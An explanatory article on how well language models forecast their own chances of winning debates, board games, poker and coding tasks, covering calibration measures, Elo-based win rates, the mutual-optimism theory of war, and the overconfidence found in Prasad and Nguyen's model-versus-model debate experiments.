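# Language models predicting their own chances of winning games and competitive tasks

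## What the models are asked, and how a forecast of winning is scored

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play games and argue in debates, and they can also give a numerical estimate of their own chance of winning. Researchers have begun to compare these estimates with the results, or with what is arithmetically possible. This work is part of a wider study of how far people can trust a model's stated confidence. It differs from the rest of that study because the right estimate depends on the strength of an opponent.

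In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had two copies of the same model debate a policy question, such as whether US voters should be able to recall their state governors. They told each copy that its opponent was "without question another copy of yourself", with the same competence. Each copy wrote an opening speech and then privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Because the two sides were equally matched, their ratings should have averaged 50%. Over twelve openings, Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an average of 71%, and OpenAI's o3-mini gave 70%.

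There is little direct evidence outside debate on whether such forecasts are generally biased towards success, by how much, and whether they change with the wording, the opponent and the stakes. The debate experiments date from February to May 2025, so the models in them are several generations old. Some related studies score what models state about positions and hidden cards in the middle of a game, others ask coding agents whether they will finish a job, and a few ask people the same questions.

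### When the question comes, and what it is about

A win forecast is the probability a model gives that it will win a contest, stated before the result is known. Before play, the model has the rules and any information about the opponent in the prompt. During play, it also has the moves so far. If it forecasts after play ends but before the result is known, it can see the whole contest.

Experiments do not always fit these stages neatly. In the debates, both sides wrote their opening speeches at the same time, and each placed its first bet after finishing its own speech but before reading the other's, so that bet is not quite a forecast from before play. In the rebuttal and final rounds, each debater could read all the speeches from earlier rounds, but not the one its opponent was writing. Each debater therefore placed every bet, including the last, just after arguing its own side and before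 reading its opponent's speech from that round.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separated forecasts made before, during and after the work. Agents (models that act through tools, here by reading and editing code) attempted 100 programming tasks, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the second agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch without any test results.

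Under the definition in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent's stated confidence at each step should equal the probability that the whole attempt ends in success, given the prompt, the agent's earlier actions and the feedback it has received. The target is the final outcome because a long task usually allows several good next steps, so whether a given step was correct has no single answer. A good step also doesn't guarantee success, since a player in a game can find the best move in a position that is already lost.

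These coding estimates are forecasts of completing a task, with no opponent trying to prevent it. If the task is easy enough, every agent that attempts it may be right to give itself an 80% chance, but two opponents in a zero-sum contest, where one side's win is the other's loss, cannot both be right to do so.

A belief about one feature of a game is narrower than either kind of forecast. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven models at one table of no-limit Texas hold'em and, among many other measures, checked the equity figures in their written reasoning. Equity is the share of the pot a hand would win on average if the dealer turned over all the remaining cards. A model could state its equity exactly and still misjudge its chance of winning the session, which also depends on how six opponents bluff and fold over twenty hands.

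A forecaster may also have no side in the game. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports an experiment in which models and people estimated how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw, and then how likely a draw was. Together, the two answers give the probability of a win, a loss and a draw. Someone who answers 60% and 20% has implied that the first player wins 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and loses 32% of the time. Asking only "how likely are you to win?" leaves it unclear how the forecaster counted draws.

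### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The base rate is the share of contests that players in a given position win, such as 50% between two identical players. Overconfidence here means that stated chances of success are higher, on average, than the success rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's opening bets against itself averaged about 21 percentage points too high.

Calibration is a stricter test. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so a calibrated player wins about 70% of the contests in which it gives itself a 70% chance. A player's average forecast can match its win rate even when its calibration is poor. Suppose a player says 90% before half of its games and 10% before the other half, and wins half the games in each group. Its average forecast and win rate are both 50%, but both forecasts are off by 40 points.

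Discrimination is a forecaster's ability to give higher probabilities to the contests it wins than to those it loses. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can lack this ability. For example, a model that always gives itself a 50% chance of winning a debate against its own copy is calibrated across the two sides, but its forecasts don't help predict which debates it will win. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen win received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen loss. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

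In the coding study, Kaddour and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex review finished patches. Its forecasts of success averaged 73%, against a true rate of 35%, and its AUROC was only 0.58. Forecasts made before any work began reached 0.62 with less information, although with 100 tasks the margins of error overlap almost entirely. A standard statistical correction reduced the typical gap between the review forecasts and the observed frequency of success from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of correction moves all the forecasts along one smooth curve without changing their order, so it doesn't make the model better at telling good patches from bad ones. Overconfidence is the easier of the two problems to correct, provided there are enough past results to measure it.

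The Brier score takes in both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and lower is better. Take a player who always says 73%, close to the average opening bet when different models debated each other, and who wins half its games:

- In each win the error is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which squares to 0.0729.
- In each loss the error is 0.73, which squares to 0.5329.
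- Half of each gives a score of 0.303.

A player with the same results who always says 50% scores 0.25. The difference looks small because both scores include the same 0.25 of uncertainty. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is the uncertainty, which a forecaster can remove only by telling the contests apart. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, which is 0.23², or about 0.053, for the previous player. Because the error is squared, a player who always says 100% does far worse, at 0.5.

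The same formula shows that a model does best under this score by forecasting honestly, since the penalty is zero only when f equals p. A bet may not reward honesty in this way. Under Prasad and Nguyen's rules, each debater started with 100 tokens, the winner received its own stake and its opponent's, and the loser forfeited its stake. If "received its own stake" means only that the winner got it back, a larger stake can never help, and a debater trying to collect tokens should bet nothing. If the winner received an equal amount on top, it should bet everything whenever its chance exceeds 50%. Neither reading rewards a stake equal to the win probability, so the payoffs gave the models no incentive to forecast accurately. One debater reasoned that its copy would bet high and that it should therefore bet the maximum. It is still fair to read the bets as forecasts, because the instructions asked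 for the perceived chance of winning and an automated check found that most bets agreed with the reasoning written beside them.

### Real win rates, and the forecasts they call for

Scoring also requires a trustworthy result, which debates don't reliably provide. Six AI judges ruled on each of the 60 debates between different models, and they were unanimous in only 23. In games with fixed rules, the rules determine the winner. Game Arena, a platform run by the competition site Kaggle with Google DeepMind, has produced many such results. It prompts models for their next action, not a forecast, so it provides win rates that can be compared with forecasts from other experiments.

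*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a first release in which ten models met in every possible pairing. Each pair played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour, and 20,000 hands of two-player poker, with every sequence of cards played twice and the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. The team also converted the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong chess program, into a win probability for each position. Forecasts made during play can be compared with these probabilities, but the comparison is imperfect because a model can also lose from a good position by failing four times in a row to give a legal move.

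Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, extended the results to 39 models, ten games and 147,015 matches, with most of the data running to November 2026. They report strength as an Elo rating, a number whose differences translate into expected scores. For players A and B with ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

In chess, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 1647.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1314.7. The 333-point difference gives Gemini an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−333/400)), or about 87%, and Claude about 13%. Each rating has a margin of roughly 40 points, and at the extremes of both margins Gemini's expected score would be about 81% or 91%. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to all the chess results, not from a tally of games between these two models.

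An expected score differs from a chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win. Gemini could reach 87% by winning 87 games in 100 and losing 13, or by winning 74 and drawing 26. Claude's chance of winning outright is therefore at most 13%. If Claude forecast a 50% chance of winning before such a game, it would be too high by at least 37 points.

Nor can a model work out the right number from its general strength. The ratings put the same two opponents in very different positions from one board game to the next:

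| Game | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1647.7 | 1314.7 | 87% |
| Four in a Row | 994.5 | 810.8 | 74% |
| Lines of Action | 1273.8 | 1116.9 | 71% |
| Checkers | 1375.0 | 1319.4 | 58% |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.0 | 906.6 | 0.5% |

A zero means only that a model was the weakest in that game, because Plomecka and colleagues start each game's scale there. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, so a forecast based on its reputation would get its place in that game almost exactly backwards.

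A player's chance of winning also depends on whether it moves first or which side it argues. In Dark Hex, a connection game in which the opponent's stones stay hidden, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. In the debates between different models, the AI judges gave the win to the Opposition side 71.7% of the time, and Prasad and Nguyen could not explain why. If that figure reflects a real advantage, an Opposition debater could reasonably forecast a 70% chance of winning even against a copy of itself, as long as the copy forecast about 30%.

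The base rate drops as the number of players rises. Seven equal players at a poker table each have a 14.3% chance of winning, so a model that answered 50% would be claiming three and a half times its share. In *Poker Arena*, the seven models' shares of hands won ranged from 6.3% for Kimi K2 to 19.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The question should also specify whether winning means taking a hand, finishing first in a session, or gaining chips overall, because the results can differ. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first in 14 of the 50 sessions, or 28%, well above its share of hands won. GPT-5.4 won 18% of the hands, more than an equal share, but lost chips overall.

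## What follows when both players expect to win

A two-player game that can't end in a draw has exactly one winner. If both players forecast every game, we can therefore test the forecasts as a group without knowing who won. This is useful for debates, where the AI judges often disagreed with one another.

### Counting the wins

Prasad and Nguyen collected 120 opening bets in the 60 debates between different models. The bets averaged 72.9%, which adds up to 87.5 expected wins when only 60 were available. The average should have been 50% whoever won, so it was about 23 points too high. By the final speeches it had risen to 83.3%, or about 100 expected wins.

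Poor judging doesn't weaken this argument, because a judge who favours the Opposition or tosses a coin changes which side wins but not the number of wins. Chance doesn't explain the result either. The opening bets had a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the mean would be uncertain by only about one point even if the two bets in each debate were correlated.

The count applies to the group, so it doesn't show that every model was overconfident. A model that averaged 75% may have been good enough to win three debates in four. But the lowest average among the ten models was 65.4%, and they can't all have won that often. For seven models to each win at least as often as they forecast, they would have needed at least 62 wins together, which is more than the debates allowed, so at least four of the ten were overconfident. In a self-debate, the same model argues both sides, so its forecasts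 have to average 50% to be accurate.

Prasad and Nguyen argue that the rise in the bets is irrational because opposing arguments should moderate extreme confidence. But a single debater has good reason to raise its forecast after reading a weak speech from its opponent. The opponent should then tend to lower its forecast, and the average across both sides should stay at 50% in every round. The 10-point rise in that average was therefore a mistake, even if some individual rises were reasonable.

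### Why two high forecasts can both be honest

Prasad and Nguyen also call it "a logical impossibility" for both sides of a debate to claim more than a 75% chance of winning. This is wrong because a forecast depends on what the forecaster has seen, and the two sides may have seen different things.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses a dice game to show how both players can reasonably expect to win. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own, and the higher number wins. Suppose Alice rolls a 5 and Bob rolls a 6. Alice would beat four of the six numbers Bob might have, so she forecasts a 67% chance of winning. Bob would beat five of the six numbers Alice might have, so he forecasts 83%. The forecasts add up to 150%, but neither player has made a mistake. Over many rolls, the low forecasts they make after rolling a 1 or a 2 balance the high ones.

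The debaters had private information too, in the speech each had just written, but it became a smaller share of what they knew as the debate went on. Each had seen one of two speeches at the opening bet and five of six at the final one. Honest forecasts by the two sides should therefore usually have moved closer to adding up to 100%, but their average sum rose from 146% to 167%.

### How often both sides can claim 75%

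Private information can excuse some pairs of high forecasts, but only up to a limit. Let *a* be the share of games in which one player claims at least a chance *t* of winning, *b* the share in which the other player does, and *f* the share in which both do. The limit follows from counting wins again:

- If the players are calibrated, they win at least a fraction *t* of the games in which they make such a claim. Per game played, their high claims must therefore produce at least *t*(*a* + *b*) wins.
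- Those wins can come only from games in which at least one player made a high claim. These are a share *a* + *b* − *f* of all games, and each has one winner. So *t*(*a* + *b*) ≤ *a* + *b* − *f*, which rearranges to *f* ≤ (1 − *t*)(*a* + *b*).
- There is only one win per game overall, so *t*(*a* + *b*) ≤ 1, and *a* + *b* is at most 1/*t*.

Putting the last two results together gives:

*f* ≤ (1 − *t*) / *t*

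At a threshold of 50%, the formula gives 1, so it sets no limit. At 75%, both players can make the claim in at most one third of games, and at 90%, in at most one ninth. The limit falls to zero only at 100%.

A simple card game reaches the limit of one third. A dealer gives each player one card from a set of two strong cards and one weak card, and each player sees only their own. A strong card beats the weak one, and a coin toss decides between two strong cards. A player with a strong card is certain to win if the other player has the weak card, and has an even chance if the other player also has a strong card. These two cases are equally likely, so the correct forecast is 75%. Both players get strong cards in one third of games, and in those games both honestly forecast a 75% chance of winning.

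The hands in this game are linked, because two weak cards can never meet. *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2016) describes a model in which each side is independently strong or weak with equal probability. If a strong side always beats a weak one and equals have even chances, a strong side should again forecast 75%, but two strong sides now meet in only a quarter of cases. When evenly matched, calibrated players have independent information, a quarter is also the largest share of cases in which both can forecast at least 75%. Debaters who argue the same motion and read most of the same speeches don't have independent information, so one third is the safer limit for them.

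In 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7%), both sides finished more than 75% confident of winning. If the debaters were calibrated, we would expect this in at most a third of the debates, or 20. If the debates were independent and the true rate were one third, 37 would be more than four and a half standard deviations above the expected number, so these debaters, taken together, were not calibrated.

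The self-debates don't support the same conclusion. The share was 35.0% (21 of 60 debates) when the bets were private and 33.3% (20 of 60) when both sides could see them, so both results are about at the limit of one third. Prasad and Nguyen describe the threshold as both "above 75%" and "at least 75%". If they counted only bets above 75%, the limit is slightly lower than one third, but a difference of one or two debates in 60 is well within chance. When the prompt told both copies that their chance was exactly 50%, the share was zero.

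In 61.7% of all 240 debates (by coincidence the same figure), both sides put their chances of winning above 50%. This doesn't prove anything either, although Prasad and Nguyen also call it mathematically impossible. Calibrated players could both give forecasts above 50% in nearly every game, as long as those forecasts were only slightly above 50%.

For the self-debates, the averages are stronger evidence of overconfidence than individual pairs of bets. With private bets, the final mean was 75.2%, which is 25 points too high for a model facing its copy. Even copies told that their chance was 50% finished with a mean of 57.1%, although no pair of them broke the limit. The models were therefore overconfident on average by the end of the debate in all these conditions, but a particular pair of high bets doesn't prove an error or show which debater made it.

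### The cost of disagreeing when players could settle

The debaters could not call off the contest. When players can settle instead, the sum of their forecasts helps determine whether they do. Political scientists have closely studied whether wars can happen because both sides expect to win.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and the winner of a fight takes all of it. Fighting costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂, measured as fractions of the prize, and they forecast their chances of winning as *p*₁ and *p*₂. The first side expects *p*₁ − *c*₁ from a fight, and the second expects *p*₂ − *c*₂. If a settlement gives the first side a share *x* and the second side the rest, both prefer it to fighting, or are at least indifferent, when:

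*p*₁ − *c*₁ ≤ *x* ≤ 1 − *p*₂ + *c*₂

Such a share exists only if:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ ≤ 1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂

If both sides agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning and each would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting, both can accept any settlement that gives the first side between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. If each forecasts a 72.9% chance for itself, the forecasts add up to 1.458, and no settlement satisfies both unless fighting would destroy at least 0.458 of the prize. Only the sum of the forecasts matters here, so forecasts of 40% and 90% are as hard to reconcile as two forecasts of 65%.

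Political scientists call a sum above 100% mutual optimism, although some keep the term for a sum so high that no settlement is possible. Peace is even harder to guarantee when neither side can check how strong the other is. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) shows that peace is certain only if the prize is large enough to give each side what its strongest possible type would expect from fighting. If a strong side received a better settlement with no risk of war, a weak side would pretend to be strong. Every type must therefore expect the same share, and that share has to satisfy the strongest. In the model where each side is independently strong or weak, guaranteeing peace requires the two sides' combined costs of fighting to be at least half the prize, even though two strong sides meet only a quarter of the time.

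### Do rational players fight because both are optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative power. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) considers this explanation incomplete. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides in any war would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. If they disagree about who is stronger, they have a reason to exchange information until they can agree on a deal.

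Fearon's explanation is that states also have a reason to lie. A state that seems stronger can get a better settlement, so its opponent can't simply believe what it says about its army or its willingness to fight. Trying to prove these things may itself risk war. Fearon adds that states may fail to settle because one of them would later have an incentive to break the agreement. A prize that the sides can't divide could also prevent a settlement, though Fearon finds this less convincing because states can usually add payments or concessions on other issues.

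Fey and Ramsay went further in 2007 and argued that mutual optimism alone can't lead rational players to fight. In their dice game, Alice and Bob play only if both agree to, and each then pays a small fee. If Alice considers only her own die, she should agree to play when she rolls a 4, 5 or 6, and so should Bob. But if Bob agrees only when he has at least a 4, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should decline. Bob reasons in the same way. Once both decline with a 4, a 5 can at best tie, so they decline with that too. If both have 6s, they tie and lose the fee, so they never play.

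The general proof applies the averaging argument only to the cases in which the two sides fight. Fighting is worthwhile for a side only if its average forecast over those cases is at least its average settlement plus its costs. But the two average forecasts add up to 1, as do the two average settlements, and the costs are above zero, so the condition can't hold for both sides. The proof assumes that the sides held the same beliefs before receiving any private information, that both know when a fight is about to start, and that either can choose a settlement instead.

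The result still holds if players sometimes ignore bad news or fail to draw conclusions from silence. It can fail if a player rules out the true state, or if the players start with different beliefs that differences in information don't explain. The theorem might therefore not apply to a model that expects to succeed regardless of what it has seen.

Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that the theorem gives each side an unrealistic power to impose peace. They take two evenly matched states that would each lose 0.25 by fighting, so each expects 0.25 from a war. If the available settlement gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2, the second would rather fight. Under Fey and Ramsay's rules, the first can impose the settlement anyway, though a real state in the second's position could attack.

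In the model Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one state makes a final offer, and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose the state receiving the offer knows whether it is strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. Fighting would cost each side 0.1. The proposer can offer 0.65, which either type accepts, or 0.15, which only a weak opponent accepts. If the proposer thinks the two types are equally likely, offering 0.65 leaves it with 0.35, while offering 0.15 gives it 0.85 half the time and a war worth 0.15 the other half, an average of 0.5. It therefore offers 0.15, and a strong opponent fights. The proposer forecasts a 50% chance of winning and its strong opponent forecasts 75%. These sum to 1.25, which is above the limit of 1.2.

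The inequality doesn't match the outcome exactly, however. If the proposer thinks there is a 70% chance that its opponent is strong, it forecasts only a 40% chance of winning. The two forecasts now add up to 1.15, so some settlements would suit both sides better than war. The low offer is still slightly better for the proposer, averaging 0.36 against 0.35, and a strong opponent still rejects it. In this example, war comes from the proposer's gamble on a better deal, even though the forecasts leave room to settle.

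Slantchev and Tarar say that war occurs in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic. In their 2016 reply, Fey and Ramsay objected that this is true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar count the proposer as optimistic exactly when its beliefs lead it to risk war. When both sides have private information, Fey and Ramsay find that mutual optimism is never both necessary and sufficient for war, under any of the definitions they consider. Bas and Schub studied secret alliances and concluded that mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict, according to the Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*.

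This dispute is about players who reason correctly from what they know. Slantchev and Tarar accept that irrational optimism could cause a war more simply, since a side convinced of its superiority will learn nothing from its opponent's willingness to fight. The debaters' optimism was at least partly unfounded, because private information alone can't push the average forecast above 50% except by chance. They could also have reasoned as Alice does in the dice game. When the bets were public, a debater that saw its copy bet high had a reason to lower its own forecast, unless it thought the bet was a bluff. But making the bets public only reduced the number of debates in which both copies finished above 75% from 21 to 20.

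## Debates in which each model bets on itself

The debates run by Prasad and Nguyen are the most direct controlled test of whether language models expect to win too often.

### The design

Ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba took part. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's best model in early 2025, and a DeepSeek model small enough to run on a home computer. The models debated six policy motions. Besides the recall of state governors, the topics included whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market and whether governments should leave most space operations to private companies. The Proposition argued for the motion and the Opposition against it.

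Each debate had three rounds: an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the debater wrote down a bet from 0 to 100 and a private explanation of it. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions, which gave them 1,440 bets:

- Different models debated each other.
- Each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt told it that the copy was equally capable.
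- Each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt added that its chance of winning was exactly 50%.
- Each model debated a copy of itself, and both sides could see each other's bets.

In the three conditions with copies, each model debated itself once on every motion, so it placed twelve bets per round. Twelve bets per model are enough to estimate the average of all ten models to within a point or two, but the averages for single models are much less precise.

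The correct average is 50% in every round of every condition. These are the averages the models gave:

| Condition | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 10.3 |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 |
| Copies told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 10.7 |

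Only one of the twelve averages is correct, and the prompt had supplied that number. Every average rose from each round to the next, but for the copies that were told their odds, the last increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### How much the models differed

The averages for single models vary widely, especially in debates against a copy:

| Model | Different models, opening | Different models, closing | Copies, opening | Told 50%, opening | Told 50%, closing |
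|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7% | 83.3% | 71.3% | 54.6% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 82.7% | 56.3% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.6% | 80.0% | 54.6% | 49.2% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B | 79.1% | 86.4% | 76.7% | 55.8% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4% | 64.0% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.5% | 88.3% | 68.8% | 53.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 82.1% | 67.1% | 57.1% | 65.8% |
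| o3-mini | 77.5% | 84.5% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 73.3% | 88.8% | 62.1% | 43.3% | 61.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8% | 92.8% | 70.8% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

Before debating a copy of themselves, nine of the ten models put their chance of winning above 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Chat overestimated their chances by only about five percentage points, while the small DeepSeek model overestimated by 27. The average initial estimate across all ten models was 64.1%, close to the 65% that Prasad and Nguyen cite for human debaters.

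Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. Its twelve opening bets against a copy averaged 43.3%, but they varied so much (a standard deviation of 27 points) that the true average could easily be 50%. The evidence for underconfidence is stronger in the other conditions. Gemini averaged 36.3% with a prompt giving its chance as 50%, and 34.6% when its bets were visible to its copy.

Gemini's low confidence in its debating ability may be justified. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) ranked several models by their debate results, after balancing which side each argued. OpenAI's o3 scored 107.6 on an Elo scale and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −53.8, which gives Gemini about a 28% chance of beating o3. But a weak debater still has a 50% chance of beating a copy of itself. Against other models, where weakness would lower its chances, Gemini forecast about a 65% chance of winning.

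Three of the models, o3-mini, QwQ-32B and the small DeepSeek model, are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When debating a different model, these three gave the highest opening forecasts. When the prompt included the odds, o3-mini and QwQ-32B were the only models whose average forecasts stayed within half a percentage point of 50% from the opening speech to the closing one. The extra reasoning seems to have helped them keep to a forecast they had been given, but it did not lead them to a sensible one when they had to work it out themselves. This is only weak evidence, since there were just three reasoning models and two of them were fairly small.

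### What the debaters did with facts about the opponent

Models' opening forecasts of winning were about nine points lower when they debated a copy of themselves than when they debated a different model, probably because the prompt told them the opponent was their equal. The change varied widely between models. DeepSeek Chat lowered its forecast by 20 points and Gemini by 22, while Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its forecast by less than half a point and Gemma 3 raised its forecast by about one.

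Most of the models moved towards the correct 50% and stopped well short of it.

Telling the models the odds outright lowered their average opening forecast to 50.0%, but some models forecast too high and others too low. GPT-4o-mini opened at 57.1% and the small DeepSeek model at 55.8%, while Gemini opened at 36.3% and Qwen-Max at 43.3%. Excluding Gemini and Qwen-Max, the remaining eight models averaged 52.6%.

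The same two models account for about half of the later rise to 57.1%. Both opened well below 50% and finished above it, gaining about 18 points each. Most of Gemini's gain corrected an opening bet that was too low. The other eight models rose on average from 52.6% to 56.9%, a smaller increase than in the overall figures. Still, no model finished below 50%, and GPT-4o-mini finished at 65.8% even though its instructions gave the true figure as 50%.

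In another variant, the prompt described the opponent as a highly skilled debater. Someone told this would normally become less hopeful, but the models' opening forecasts averaged 63.9%, almost the same as against an ordinary copy. Their forecasts then rose by 6.7 points to about 70.6%, a smaller rise than against an ordinary copy. The description is too vague to imply a particular forecast for one debater, but if both sides receive it, their forecasts should still average 50%.

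Making the bets public barely changed them on average. The mean opening and closing bets were each within about one point of the private ones, a difference well within chance. GPT-4o-mini opened six points higher in public, while the small DeepSeek model opened seven points lower. With only twelve bets each, these differences may also be due to chance.

Private bets were no lower than public ones, which suggests the debaters were not betting high mainly to intimidate their opponents. Seeing a copy's high bet did not make them more cautious, since the average bet still rose by nearly 11 points.

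### Confidence that grows during the contest

In the debates between different models, nine of the ten models finished with a higher average than they started with. Gemini was again the exception, falling from 65.4% to 64.0%. Gemma 3 rose by about 21 points, and QwQ-32B finished at 92.8%.

Prasad and Nguyen's breakdown of the closing bets shows that both debaters were above 50% in 87.5% of the 240 debates. Their text gives a figure of 61.7%, which is too low, apparently because it leaves out debates in which one side finished above 75% and the other between 51% and 75%. The correction doesn't affect the evidence for overconfidence, which is based on the average bets.

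Other research has found that chatbots' confidence can grow, or at least not fall, when the evidence should have reduced it. Psychologists asked people and chatbots to estimate their own performance before and after a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that people lowered their estimates somewhat after doing badly, while the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Unlike in a debate, the chatbots had no opponent and were not asked to argue for anything.

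Studies of debates over questions with a right answer are closer in form, although they record confidence in an answer rather than in winning. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models discussed problems about cause and effect until they agreed. They were much more confident in the agreed answer than they had been in their initial answers. A model that changed its mind usually became more confident, and one that defended its answer did not become less confident. The high levels are hard to interpret because the instructions told both models to be confident. The rise is also easier to justify than the one in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment. Two models that first disagree and then agree each have some reason to be more confident in the answer, whereas in a contest only one side can win, so an opponent's confidence is a reason to expect a lower chance of winning.

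*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) followed agents through two rounds of discussion. Their confidence in the second round correlated strongly with their confidence in the first (0.69) but barely with whether they were right (0.10). Answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct about 58% of the time, less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. The agents still became slightly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606 between the rounds.

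In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate made a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The study compared copies of a model that debated each other with copies that reviewed their own answers alone. On hard general-knowledge questions, the Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it worked alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after debating. Depending on the model, between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores were exactly 100, which left little room for any difference. Mistral's small model Ministral averaged 98.1% confidence on hard arithmetic problems but got 14.4% of them right.

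Prasad and Nguyen's debaters were less extreme than this, and their bets changed during the debate. Debating did not reliably make the models' confidence more accurate in any of these experiments. It is less clear whether arguing itself raises confidence, because none of the experiments included a debater that placed its second and third bets without arguing in between.

### Asking the debater to consider losing

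Another variant tested a remedy by making the debater consider how it could lose as well as how it could win before betting. Average confidence rose from 67.0% at the opening to 70.1% at the close, an increase of about 3 points, compared with 11 in the ordinary debates where the model faced a copy of itself.

The debaters' confidence started three points higher than in the ordinary self-debates and finished five points lower, still 20 points above the correct average. The exercise seems to have slowed the growth in confidence without reducing the debaters' initial optimism. One possible reason is that a debater writing its opening speech hasn't seen an opposing case yet, so it has to think of its own reasons for losing, whereas by the closing speech its opponent has supplied some.

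Prasad and Nguyen also asked debaters to take a third-person view of the contest, which is sensible because people often judge other people's prospects more soberly than their own. However, this is a weak way to separate forecasting from advocacy, because the model has just written one side's speech and will soon write the next. A cleaner test would give the same speeches to a fresh copy of the model with no side in the debate and ask it for each side's probability of winning. If the fresh copy's two probabilities added up to 100% while the debaters' did not, the error would come from taking part in the debate.

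Of all these changes to the prompt, only stating the odds made a large difference, lowering the closing average by 18 points. Considering defeat lowered it by about 5, a skilled opponent by 4 to 5, and publicity by 1. This is not very encouraging for practical use, because in most contests nobody knows the right odds to put in the prompt, and anyone who did would not need the model's forecast.

### Private reasoning and the number beside it

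Prasad and Nguyen had a language model judge how confident each private explanation sounded, then compared this with the bet. Some explanations did not match the bets, which they take as a sign that a model's written reasoning may not show how it arrived at its bet.

Some of the mismatches have less troubling explanations. Phrases such as "strong position" don't correspond to a particular percentage, so the model checking them had to guess one and will sometimes have guessed badly. Other mismatches may arise because a debater bets strategically. The one that bet the maximum did so because it expected its copy to bet high, so its bet followed from its reasoning but wasn't a forecast of its chance of winning.

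This second possibility matters more for the main results because it could affect the averages. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models stated their confidence in claims about future events, then placed bets at market odds. Their bets often conflicted with their stated confidence. A model that bets high in a debate might therefore give a much lower number if simply asked its chances of winning.

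Prasad and Nguyen asked for one number to serve as both stake and probability, so their data can't entirely rule out that the models treated it only as a stake. But in the debates where the prompt stated a 50% chance of winning, most of the models opened within about six points of 50, which suggests that they read the scale as a probability. A gambler offered even odds on an even chance gains nothing on average from any bet, and so could stake any amount from 0 to 100. The models may have copied the number from the prompt, but that would still require treating the field as a place for a chance of winning.

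### The trouble with the judges

The AI judges often disagreed with each other. When Prasad and Nguyen had the same model judge a debate more than once, it sometimes picked different winners. Inconsistent verdicts limit how accurate a forecast can be, so a Brier score calculated from them would partly measure the judges' inconsistency.

A second problem is that the Opposition won 43 of the 60 debates. That is more than three standard deviations above the 30 expected if the sides were evenly matched, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The motions may have been easier to attack than to defend, or the judges may have favoured the Opposition for some other reason. Either way, a model's record depends heavily on how often it argued for the Opposition.

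The assigned side can also matter because of a model's existing views. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched the views they had expressed beforehand. If two identical copies of a model debate carbon markets and the model already agrees with the Opposition, the copy on that side has an advantage.

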